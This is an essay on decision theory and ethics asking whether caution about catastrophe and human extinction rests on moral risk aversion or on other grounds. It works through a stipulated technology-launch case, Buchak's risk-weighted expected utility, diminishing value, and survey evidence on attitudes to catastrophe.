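# Does caution about catastrophe and extinction rest on moral risk aversion?

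## What is being asked, and a case to test the answers

Many people think that we should err on the side of caution when a choice could end in catastrophe. This view appears in arguments about climate policy, geo-engineering and advanced AI, and it has most force when the catastrophe would be human extinction. People may hold it for quite different reasons. Some think that the loss would be enormous. Others think that nobody could undo it, that nobody knows how likely it is, or that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Still others think that a bad possibility deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. This last attitude, when it concerns the moral worth of outcomes, is called moral risk aversion. The question is whether caution about catastrophe and extinction depends on moral risk aversion, or whether some other reason is enough to justify it.

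### The terms

Caution, or precaution, here means accepting a loss to lower the chance or the size of a catastrophe. A laboratory that gives up a promising experiment because the pathogen might escape is cautious in this sense. The word also has another sense in ethics. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* (Matheson 2021) states a principle on which you should not do something if you know that refraining is not wrong and you ought to believe that doing it is seriously wrong, or at least suspend judgment about whether it is. This principle deals with doubt about whether an act is wrong, whereas caution about catastrophe deals with doubt about what the act will cause. The laboratory's staff could be quite sure of their ethics and still not know whether the pathogen will escape.

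"Catastrophe" is harder to define. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* begins with a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people. The country observed two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few would call those deaths a catastrophe. Stefánsson reviews several definitions that try to explain the difference. Martin Peterson sets a threshold on a scale of desirability and counts any outcome at or below it as catastrophic. Ralph Keeney holds that if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with the larger possible toll is more catastrophic, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Richard Posner defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems disconnected from the events before it.

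All of these definitions have problems. On Peterson's, the verdict about the roads depends on whether we treat many separate deaths as one outcome or as many. Keeney's requires precise probabilities, which, as Stefánsson points out, nobody has for AI or geo-engineering. Stefánsson endorses none of them. A threshold is enough here, because almost anyone who sets one will put human extinction below it, and extinction is a single outcome however one counts.

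An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would qualify even though people survive it.

The moral value of an outcome is how good it is when no one's interests are favoured over anyone else's, measured on a scale set independently of risk. The expected moral value of an option is the sum of the moral values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A risk-neutral agent ranks options only by their expected moral value.

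Risk neutrality in this sense is expected utility theory applied to morality, with moral value in place of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory uses a utility function to assign numbers to consequences and a probability function to assign numbers to events, then combines the two into a probability-weighted average.

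The rule treats an outcome below the catastrophe threshold like any other, so gains elsewhere will outweigh it if they are large enough or its probability is small enough. Stefánsson's uncomfortable example is a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1 per cent but carries some risk of human extinction. Expected utility theory implies that there is some level of risk, perhaps tiny, at which we should go ahead. He also gives the standard reply that we all accept small risks of death for modest benefits, as when someone crosses a road to pick up a $10 bill. Under the same rule, cutting the probability of a given catastrophe from 0.51 to 0.50 is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 0.01 to zero, though many people would pay more to eliminate the danger altogether.

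### The launch case

Suppose a society has to decide whether to launch a powerful new technology. If it launches, there is a 0.9 probability that all goes well and the future has a moral value of 100, and a 0.1 probability that humanity goes extinct, which has a value of 0. If it holds back, it is certain to get a good future with a value of 85.

| Option | If the technology is safe (0.9) | If it is not (0.1) | Expected value |
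|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 | 0 (extinction) | 90 |
| Hold | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The expected value of Launch is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Hold gives 85, so a risk-neutral agent launches. (The zero only marks where the scale begins. It does not mean that extinction is a matter of indifference, and adding the same number to all the values would leave the ranking as it is.)

Compared with Launch, Hold gives up 15 units if the technology is safe and saves 85 units if it is not. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss is 13.5 and the saving is 8.5, so Hold's expected value is 5 units lower. A risk-neutral agent would still switch to Hold if the probability of extinction rose above 0.15, so she would already do much of what people call erring on the safe side. The disagreement begins below that point, and anyone who thinks Hold is right at 0.10 needs a further reason.

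Such a reason can be an objection either to the description of the case or to the rule that ranks options by their average. An objection to the description would be that 85 leaves out something good about holding back, or that nobody knows enough to justify the figure of 0.1. An objection to the rule would apply even if every figure were right. Each later section applies one candidate reason to this case to determine whether, and under what conditions, it makes Hold the better choice.

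The philosopher Shang Long Yeo describes a similar case in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. A captain finds 50 people stranded on an island in a storm and can attempt one of two rescues. The first has a 90 per cent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 per cent chance of saving none. The second is certain to save exactly 45, with a lottery to pick the five who die. Both save 45 people in expectation, so an agent who is neutral about risk to lives may choose either. In the launch case the safe option is worse on average, as if the second rescue saved only 42 or 43 people, so a preference for safety just strong enough to break ties would not justify Hold.

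### Three things called risk aversion

It is natural to call someone who prefers Hold "risk-averse", but the term covers attitudes that have little to do with one another. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, start from the standard definition in economics. A person is risk-averse with respect to some good if, for every quantity of it, she prefers that quantity for sure to any gamble with the same expected quantity. Someone who is risk-averse with respect to money, for example, prefers $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The definition describes her preferences but doesn't explain why she has them.

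One explanation is diminishing value, meaning that the second $50 would do less for her than the first. Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of and refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he must be risk-averse. The gambler, who has trained himself to be neutral about risk, disagrees. His refusal comes entirely from how he values books, since losing his only copy would be a real loss and a second and third copy would be worth almost nothing to him.

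Someone else might agree that each unit is worth as much as the last and still refuse the gamble. For example, she might think each extra year of life is as good as the one before, yet prefer five years for certain to a coin toss between ten years and immediate death. She gives the worse outcome more weight than its probability, even though its value already reflects how bad it is. When the values are moral values, this is moral risk aversion. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory formalises it. In the launch case, Hold comes out ahead only if the 10 per cent chance of extinction is weighted as though it were more than 15 per cent.

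The third attitude is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone with this attitude might bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, but refuse the same bet on an urn whose mixture nobody knows. She may have no objection to gambling itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as separate challenges to expected utility theory. The launch case stipulates a probability of 0.1, so ambiguity aversion doesn't apply unless someone doubts that figure. Such doubt is often reasonable when the probability isn't stipulated. Stefánsson suggests that experts who put a number on human extinction from AI would readily admit to guessing.

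Diminishing value and moral risk aversion are easy to confuse, partly because the usual way of measuring utility combines them by design. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's framework derives a person's utilities from the gambles she will accept. If she is indifferent between B and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of A and a one-quarter chance of C, then B lies three quarters of the way up the scale from C to A. If she prefers Hold, this method assigns the held-back future a utility above 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and counts her as maximising expected utility, which leaves nothing to argue about. The launch case therefore stipulates that 100, 85 and 0 measure moral value on a scale settled beforehand. Someone who accepts those numbers cannot then say that the last 15 units matter less than the others, because the numbers already include any such effect.

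Stefánsson and Bradley take seriously the doubt that such a scale exists. They grant that without some measure of utility independent of assumptions about risk, complaints like Hansson's could be dismissed as "literally meaningless". But they argue that decision theory has other ways of measuring value numerically, and they develop one from the work of Richard Jeffrey. They add that anyone who uses decision theory to recommend a policy must assume that the utilities exist before the recommendation does. That seems right for extinction too. If choosing Hold were itself what made the held-back future worth more than 90, we could hardly offer that figure as a reason for choosing Hold.

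This distinction affects how to read the evidence about ordinary opinion. Yeo recruited 400 people online and asked each about either the rescue or a parallel accident with toxic gas, some with the 90 per cent chance of saving everyone and some with a 10 per cent chance. They could say that the sure option was morally required, that the gamble was required, or that either was permissible. About half failed an attention check, which left 201 usable answers. In both scenarios, the fewest people said the sure option was required, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance, so it is safest to conclude only that opinions varied widely. Yeo measures benefits in lives and deliberately leaves open whether a preference for the sure rescue comes from how people value outcomes or from how they weigh probabilities. His "moral risk aversion" is therefore broader than the attitude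 defined above.

Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who thinks most people recognise a general moral demand to err on the safe side. Fifty deaths in a storm are far from extinction, and perhaps the same respondents would have insisted on safety if extinction were at stake. If so, something about extinction in particular may be moving them, and a general attitude to moral risk would not explain the difference.

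### Steele's framing

Katie Steele (2023), a philosopher at the Australian National University, takes up the same ordinary thought in her 2023 Parfit Memorial Lecture, *Reasons and Caution in Moral Deliberation*. She asks in what sense "caution" gives a moral reason for choice. She first takes caution to mean describing and valuing the consequences of actions in the morally right way. In that sense, she says, caution does provide a moral reason, but trivially.

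The launch case shows the triviality. Suppose an adviser first scored extinction by counting only the people now alive, and a colleague then persuaded her to include the generations who would never exist. If that is the right way to value extinction, the corrected score may well favour Hold. The colleague might call the correction more cautious, but the adviser should accept it because it is correct, and it would be equally correct if it favoured Launch. Such mistakes can matter a great deal in practice, but correcting them requires no separate appeal to caution.

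A more distinctive kind of caution would have to concern decisions under uncertainty, and Steele names risk aversion as the prime candidate for it. She argues that risk aversion, in any of its usual senses, gives us no convincing moral reason to prefer one option to another. This doesn't imply that Launch is the right option, or that only expected value could favour Hold. Steele herself proposes another basis for caution, which depends on an aspirational benchmark. Someone can therefore accept her claim and remain just as cautious on other grounds.

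### What depends on the answer

The choice of ground matters because the different grounds recommend caution in different places and are defeated by different facts. Suppose the case for Hold is that a society that waits can still launch later, whereas extinction rules out every later choice. That argument weakens if the opportunity will not return, or if nobody would learn anything by waiting. If the worry is instead that someone made up the figure of 0.1 in a meeting, a careful study confirming the figure would remove the worry, even though the danger would be as large as before. And if the objection is that people would be exposed to the risk without their agreement, it matters whether they agree.

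A morally risk-averse person who gives enough extra weight to the worst outcome will favour Hold even when the probability is solid, nothing more can be learned and everyone at risk has said yes. But the principle isn't specific to catastrophe. It can also require a charity to prefer a modest certain benefit to a gamble that would do more good on average, even when nobody's survival is at stake. Some people will welcome that. Those who find it strange but still want to hold back from the launch need a reason that applies to extinction and not to the charity's choice.

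A dispute over climate policy shows how one ground for caution can fail while others stand. Catriona McKinnon defended precaution by appeal to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. A critic replies, in an abstract on PhilPeople, that the worst consequence of failing to take precautions is not necessarily worse than the worst consequence of taking them. If the critic is right, maximin gives no reason to prefer precaution. Someone who wants to cut emissions because the expected damage is very large can accept this objection and still support the cuts.

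## How large stakes and diminishing value can justify caution

A risk-neutral agent has no special dislike of gambles, but she may still give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of extinction. She need only believe that extinction would destroy something of very great value. The size of the loss depends mostly on whether we count only the people who would die or also the future people who would never live.

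### What extinction would cost

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, he expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. But he thought that the difference between the two wars was much greater.

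Parfit held that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. His view makes sense because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants, perhaps for a very long time, and killing the survivors would prevent all of those lives too. If we counted only deaths, he would be wrong. In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone else would add 80 million.

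Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give a deliberately low estimate of how many future lives would be lost to extinction. They assume ten billion people per century and only a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion, more than 12,000 times the number who would die in Parfit's smaller war. They also cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defence would cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million. On their figures, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. If we counted only the eight billion people alive now, it would save 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. Both calculations are risk-neutral and use the same reduction in risk, so the results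 differ only because the first counts future people.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction using a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people instead of 99. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last were asked which gap was greater. Only 23 per cent of this group in a British sample, and 19 per cent in an American one, chose the gap between losing 80 per cent of people and losing everyone. Among British participants who were first reminded that humanity could have a long future if it survived, the figure was 50 per cent. It was 77 per cent when the text described that future as free of war, crime and sadness. Without a prompt, most people seem to think about the victims and not the future, though many will take the future into account once someone mentions it.

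Ordinary people may not act on the size of the stakes, however. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in their survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. In a separate experiment, a short training programme taught people to multiply probabilities by stakes and explained that an unlikely disaster can deserve priority if it is large enough. The training did not change their priorities. The size of the stakes is therefore probably a poor explanation of why ordinary people are cautious about extinction, when they are, though it could still be a good justification for caution.

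### How long a delay is worth

In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) calculated how long a delay would be worth accepting to reduce extinction risk. Suppose that the future will last T years if humanity survives, and that every year is equally good. A delay of d years then loses d/T of the future's value. Raising the probability of survival from 99 to 100 per cent adds about a hundredth of that value, so the gain and the loss balance when d is T/100. If survival is less likely at the start, an extra percentage point justifies a longer delay. An agent who starts at 50 per cent should accept a delay of up to about T/51 to reach 51 per cent.

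Bostrom says reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years. This is consistent with a future of a little over a billion years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, and he points out that galaxies last for billions of years.

His population figures are more speculative. He puts 10^13 stars in our supercluster (the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way), supposes that machines around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and assumes that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. That gives 10^38 simulated people at a time, and so about 10^38 lives lost for each century of delay. He converts this to 10^29 lives per second, which is rounded up, since a century has about 3.2 billion seconds and the result is nearer 3 × 10^28. His lower estimate, with ten billion biological humans around each star,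 gives about 30 trillion lives per second, consistent with his "over ten trillion". The argument about delay does not depend on these numbers, because population size affects the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally and cancels out.

The result depends on counting lives that would not otherwise exist. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For her, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, and he concludes that preventing it would be very important but would not override every other goal. If she thinks that people now alive might live to enjoy an advanced civilisation, she also has a reason to hasten its arrival, since more of them would die of old age during a delay.

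### Adding the later future to the launch case

In the launch case, suppose the scores of 100 and 85 cover only the coming century. Let the later future be worth F, and suppose that extinction would destroy it and nothing else would affect it. Launch is now worth 0.9(F + 100), and Hold is worth F + 85. Hold is better whenever F is greater than 50, so everything after this century needs to be worth only just over half as much as one very good century.

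Hold wins when the probability of extinction is above 15/(F + 100), so a larger F lets it win at much lower levels of risk. The threshold is 1 per cent when F is 1,400 and 0.1 per cent when F is 14,900. The agent who reaches these verdicts gives extinction no more weight than its probability. She is cautious only in the sense that Steele regards as trivial, because she has included something that the original scores left out.

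The calculation assumes that launching does not change the value of F, but a powerful technology might make everything that comes later better. If it multiplies F by 1.2, Launch is worth 1.08F + 90, which is more than F + 85 for every positive F, and the margin widens as F grows. The break-even multiplier is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Above that, a larger F favours Launch. The result is similar if holding back leaves people exposed to other dangers that the technology would have removed, because Hold then risks F too.

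*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which terrorists may soon have weapons that create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would be more authoritarian and would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. An agent who wants above all to minimise the risk of extinction will support the government, but a risk-neutral agent will oppose it, because a certain loss of 5 per cent of the future's value is worse in expectation than a 1 per cent risk of losing all of it. Bostrom's advice to put safety first was sound for the choice he considered, where safety required a delay, but it doesn't apply to cases where safety permanently makes the future less valuable.

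### Double or nothing

The same agent will also take gambles that most people find appalling. If she is offered a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the future and a 49 per cent chance of ending it, she accepts, because the gamble's expected value is 1.02 times what she has now. If she wins, she accepts the same offer again. The probability that anything is left after ten rounds is 0.51^10, or about 0.12 per cent. If anything is left, the future is 1,024 times as valuable as it was, so ten rounds raise the expected value by 22 per cent. Another round always raises it further, so she always accepts, and if the offers never end, she will lose everything with probability 1.

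The economist Tyler Cowen put this gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in an interview released in March 2022, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He never plainly agreed to play. He said a second Earth might not double the value if people from the first would have settled it anyway, and he wondered how a player could know that the offer was real. But he was willing to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen then compared repeated play to the St Petersburg paradox, a coin game that hardly anyone would pay much to enter even though its expected payoff is infinite. He asked whether the player would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried said not necessarily,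 since the player might end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

Cowen (2024) returned to the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, when Bankman-Fried was facing sentencing for fraud. Judge Kaplan had reportedly described him as a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on earth. The fraud doesn't refute risk neutrality, because spending customers' money without permission is wrong regardless of how gambles should be compared.

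*Flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends the risk-neutral agent, arguing that our intuitions here are terrible and that no paradox remains if we fully adopt the premise. This reply has some merit, because we picture a second Earth and feel that it would add less than the first, while the gamble stipulates that the value really doubles. Someone who keeps this in mind and still refuses the gamble can explain her refusal in two main ways. She can deny that adding more good things could keep doubling the value of the future, or she can accept that it could and weight the worse outcome by more than its probability.

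### Diminishing value

Denying that value keeps doubling is a claim about what is good, and it can favour Hold without any later future. Let 100 and 85 now stand for quantities of some good, say billions of happy lives, and let moral value be the square root of the quantity. Launch is worth 0.9 × √100 = 9, and Hold is worth √85, or about 9.22. Hold wins, and it would win at any probability of extinction above 7.8 per cent. The agent remains risk-neutral. She chooses Hold because, on her scale, the first 85 units are worth 9.22 and the last 15 are worth only 0.78. (Economic models of AI risk often make a similar assumption about consumption.)

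She also turns down double or nothing, since twice as many lives are worth only 1.41 times as much, and a 51 per cent chance of that is worth 0.72 times what she has. But she would accept the same odds of four times as many lives, which are worth twice as much. Value must have an upper limit to rule out every gamble of this kind. An agent who already has more than 51 per cent of the greatest possible value will then refuse a 51 per cent chance of any prize if the alternative is nothing.

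This can produce exactly the same behaviour as risk aversion. A second agent might think that every happy life adds as much value as the one before, but rank gambles by the average square root of the number of lives because she dislikes moral risk. The two agents would make the same choice between any two gambles over numbers of lives, so their choices would not reveal which of them was averse to risk. Buchak's theory is easier to distinguish from diminishing value over many choices, because it changes the weights on probabilities, but a single preference for Hold is consistent with her theory too.

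The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Broome thought that we can learn about value from preferences between gambles. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He took these utilities, which come from preferences between gambles, to measure how well off people are. Broome supported this kind of measure by suggesting that we have no exact notion of amounts of good to begin with, and that we give such amounts a meaning partly by deciding how to weigh good and bad possibilities against each other under uncertainty. If so, a correct preference for Hold already settles how good the held-back future is, and there is no separate moral risk aversion to describe.

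This conclusion fails if we can measure value without looking at gambles, as Stefánsson and Bradley argue we can. Choices without risk would then distinguish the two agents. Suppose each could give something up to add a billion happy lives. The agent with square-root value thinks these lives add about eight times as much value to a population of one billion as to a population of ninety billion, so she will give up more for them when the population is smaller. The risk-averse agent values them equally in both cases. That disagreement seems to make sense, and if it does, diminishing value and moral risk aversion are different grounds for choosing Hold and face different objections.

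### Do additional lives matter less?

Money has diminishing value, but Greaves and colleagues deny that the same is true of things that are good or bad in themselves, such as joy and sadness. This seems right, since the ten-billionth person doesn't enjoy her life any less just because the others exist.

Many people feel that a future can be so good that improving it further would add little value. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a society of a hundred billion people, wonderfully happy and free, with little suffering and no war. Almost nobody would think it right to exchange this society for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction, however good the better outcome was. An upper limit on value explains this reaction, but so does moral risk aversion, so the example is weak evidence for either.

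Parfit examined a view on which extra happiness stops adding value once there is enough of it in a given period. Because the limit applies to each period separately, this view still gives us a strong reason to care whether later centuries happen. His difficulty with the view concerned suffering. He compared a hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years with one in which ten million suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. If the badness of suffering also had a limit, the extra millions might hardly matter. Parfit found that very implausible and concluded that an additional person's agony is just as bad however many others are suffering.

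But if the value of happiness has a limit and the badness of suffering does not, we reach what Parfit calls the Absurd Conclusion. Imagine an enormous future population in which almost everyone lives far better than we do, while one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If these people are spread over many centuries, with ten billion living in each, every century contains a great deal of happiness and one miserable life, and the future is very good. If they all live in the same century, the value of their happiness reaches its limit while the miserable lives keep adding up, and the future is very bad. Parfit could not believe that the same lives could make the future very good or very bad depending only on when they were lived.

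Adding up all the happiness and suffering in history and applying diminishing value to the total would avoid the problem about dates, but what we ought to do would then depend on how much value exists that we cannot affect. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that the value of ancient societies or alien civilisations should matter to our decisions today. In the launch case, adding only 10 units of good that exist whatever we do, perhaps in the distant past, is enough to change the decision. Launch is then worth 0.9√110 + 0.1√10, or 9.76, and Hold is worth √95, or 9.75, so the launch goes ahead. If there is much more good that we cannot affect, the square-root curve is almost straight over the range that we can affect, and the agent behaves almost as if value did not diminish.

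A worse problem arises if there is a low limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. The universe contains roughly 10^22 star systems that we could reach, and in the worst future someone would use all of them to produce suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that even a one in 10^22 chance of this could make human survival bad in expectation. An agent who adopted diminishing value as a reason for Hold might then have a reason to welcome extinction. Richard Pettigrew has argued that moral risk aversion can lead to the same result. Diminishing value is therefore a good reason for caution about wealth and consumption, but it has much less support as a claim about the moral value of lives, and there it may not favour caution.

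### Many deaths at once

People might also be cautious because they think it especially bad for many people to die together. Keeney's definition separates this concern from concern about the number of deaths by comparing only risks with the same expected death toll. Stefánsson applies it to the contrast between the Kaprun train disaster and deaths on the road. Suppose road accidents kill exactly one person every day, and each day there is a 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills 155. Both kill one person a day on average, but the train risk is more catastrophic, so a society averse to catastrophe would worry about it more.

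Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, extend the definition to any two risks with the same expected number of deaths, and call the one with the more spread-out distribution more catastrophic. They observe that we do not always want to avoid the more catastrophic risk. The American president and vice-president fly separately, which lowers the chance of losing both but raises the chance of losing at least one. But Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. He thought they should take the same plane, because if it crashed, almost nobody would be left to grieve. The further consequences of the deaths explain both judgments, so neither judgment is evidence of a general attitude to risk.

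Rheinberger and Treich found that most of the survey evidence they reviewed was against catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 entries in their table, 13 indicate that people prefer the more catastrophic risk, three indicate aversion to it, and three are mixed. In one study, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or in separate ones. Twenty per cent thought a single accident would be worse, and 67 per cent thought separate ones would be. Baruch Fischhoff varied the number of lives at stake and the probabilities, and in every version at least 70 per cent of respondents preferred a gamble to a certain loss of life.

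Some of these results are weaker than they look. Keller and Sarin told 53 people that a disease threatened 100 islanders and that there was not enough serum. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10 per cent chance of death, or give all of it to the 50 northerners, who would then face a 5 per cent chance while the southerners faced 15. The expected number of deaths is 10 either way. All but one person chose equal doses. This counts as a preference for the more catastrophic option because the variance in the number of deaths is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, a difference that anyone is unlikely to have noticed. The participants also said that equal doses were fairer, which seems enough to explain their choice.

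The wording of a question can also reverse people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between responses to a disease that would kill 600 people. When they described the options as lives saved, 72 per cent preferred to save 200 for certain, but when they described the same options as deaths, 78 per cent preferred to gamble on nobody dying. Answers also vary with the hazard. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to catastrophe in choices about nuclear accidents, while Rheinberger's study of road accidents found none.

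All of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, most of them concerning fewer than 1,000 people, so they provide little evidence about extinction. Still, they give us some reason not to explain people's fear of extinction by assuming a widespread aversion to many deaths at once.

Even a clear preference for avoiding a risk of extinction may not reflect risk aversion. A 10 per cent chance that all eight billion people die has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of 800 million. Someone who prefers the certain deaths may be averse to catastrophe in Keeney's sense. But she may instead be counting the descendants that the 7.2 billion survivors could have. A risk-neutral agent who counts future people would share her preference.

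## Moral risk aversion and the arguments for and against it

Counting future people and letting value diminish both change the scores in the launch case. A morally risk-averse person can keep the same scores and still choose Hold, because she gives extra weight to the 10 per cent chance of extinction. Whether she may do so when other people's lives are at stake depends on how moral risk aversion works and what could justify it.

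### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak, a philosopher at Princeton, developed risk-weighted expected utility (REU) from earlier work by the economist John Quiggin and others. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, sets out the rule and applies it to policy. To score an option, list its possible outcomes from worst to best. Start with the value of the worst outcome, because the agent is sure of getting at least that. Then take each gain over the next-worse outcome, multiply it by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much, and add everything up:

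REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the values of the outcomes in ascending order, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The risk function r turns a probability into a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the rule gives the ordinary expected value.

Buchak's example is a job at a start-up that could be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. The worker is sure of at least 1. She has a 0.8 chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least another 2, and a 0.01 chance of 1 more after that. A risk-neutral worker multiplies each gain by its probability and adds up the results, valuing the job at 4.01. A risk-averse worker who squares the probabilities first values it at 3.10.

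Squaring is risk-averse because p² is a convex function, which curves upwards and lies below the line r(p) = p. Each gain over the worst outcome is therefore weighted by less than its probability, and the lost weight goes to the outcomes below it. In the start-up example, failure has a probability of 20 per cent but gets 36 per cent of the weight, while the best outcome has a probability of 1 per cent but gets only 0.01 per cent. With squaring, the REU of a gamble equals the expected utility of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

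In the launch case, the worst outcome of Launch is 0 and the only gain is 100, with probability 0.9. Squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, so Launch scores 81 and loses to Hold, which has only one outcome and scores 85. The agent has given extinction a weight of 19 per cent, although its probability is 10 per cent. Less risk aversion would also favour Hold. If r(p) is p to the power n, Hold wins whenever n is greater than about 1.54. As n increases without limit, everything except the worst outcome loses its weight, and the rule approaches maximin.

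An agent who squares probabilities switches to Hold when the chance of extinction rises above 7.8 per cent, just as the agent with square-root value does. The two rules always give the same result for a choice between a sure thing and a gamble that might yield nothing. But their results differ once we add the 10 units of good that exist whatever we do, which made the agent with square-root value launch. Under REU the extra units raise both scores equally, to 91 for Launch and 95 for Hold, so the agent still chooses Hold. Moral risk aversion can therefore avoid one of the stranger consequences of diminishing value.

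Moral risk aversion does less to rule out double-or-nothing gambles. An agent who squares probabilities refuses a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the future, since 0.51² × 2 is about 0.52, less than the 1 she keeps by refusing. But she accepts the same odds of quadrupling it, and accepts again each time she wins. Adding another round to her plan always raises its risk-weighted value, so if the offers never end she will almost certainly lose everything, just as the risk-neutral agent does.

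### Is the extra weight rational?

Buchak starts from the claim that rationality permits many attitudes to risk. Suppose you could go to music school or law school. Success as a musician would be worth 10 to you, with a probability of 0.1. Success as a lawyer would be worth 1, with a probability of 0.99, and failure at either is worth nothing. Music has a slightly higher expected value (1 against 0.99). But if you square the probabilities, which is one way to be risk-averse, law comes to 0.98 and music to 0.1, and law would still come out ahead if success in music were worth 90. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, because some people care more about making sure things don't go too badly and others care more about keeping a chance that things go very well. No argument shows that either concern should always prevail, though she thinks there are limits. It would be too cautious to choose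 law if you had a 98 per cent chance of succeeding in music, and too adventurous to choose music if the chance were one in a thousand.

Critics object that REU violates the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a circumstance in which two options lead to the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. To see the violation in the launch case, suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that an unrelated discovery will soon give us a future worth 100 whether or not we launch. If the discovery comes, Launch and Hold are equally good. If it doesn't, we face the original choice, and an agent who squares probabilities prefers Hold. But if she has to decide before she knows, Launch gives a 95 per cent chance of 100 and scores 90.25, while Hold gives at least 85 and a 50 per cent chance of 15 more, and scores 88.75. She therefore launches, even though the discovery could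 not make launching better than holding back.

A defender of REU can reply that an agent may care about the overall spread of an option's outcomes, and that the chance of dying in the launch has fallen from 10 per cent to 5. Many people's choices about money fit this reply. In Maurice Allais's famous problem, people tend to prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also tend to prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from each. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that REU can accommodate these preferences, though he also cites explanations that keep expected utility theory, such as counting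 the regret of someone who gambled away a certain million.

The reply is less convincing when we are gambling with other people's lives. If the discovery never comes, the launch exposes everyone to the same 10 per cent chance of death as in the original case. It is hard to see how we could justify that risk to them by pointing to a lucky discovery that might have come but didn't. Though this doesn't prove that REU is irrational, it makes REU an awkward basis for caution, because the amount of caution it requires can depend on prospects that the decision doesn't affect.

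The amount of caution also depends on how many gambles we consider together. Buchak says that we should evaluate whole series of choices, and that risk attitudes matter much less when a gamble is repeated. She compares a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. An agent who squares probabilities values one toss at $2.50 and takes the $4. But she values a hundred tosses at about $472 and prefers them to a certain $400, because the total will almost certainly be close to $500. Similarly, a charity that makes hundreds of small, independent grants can be morally risk-averse and still choose nearly the same grants as a risk-neutral charity. Risks of extinction don't average out, since the first failure ends the series. In practice, moral risk aversion is therefore more specific to catastrophe than we would expect from its formula.

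### Choosing for people whose attitudes we don't know

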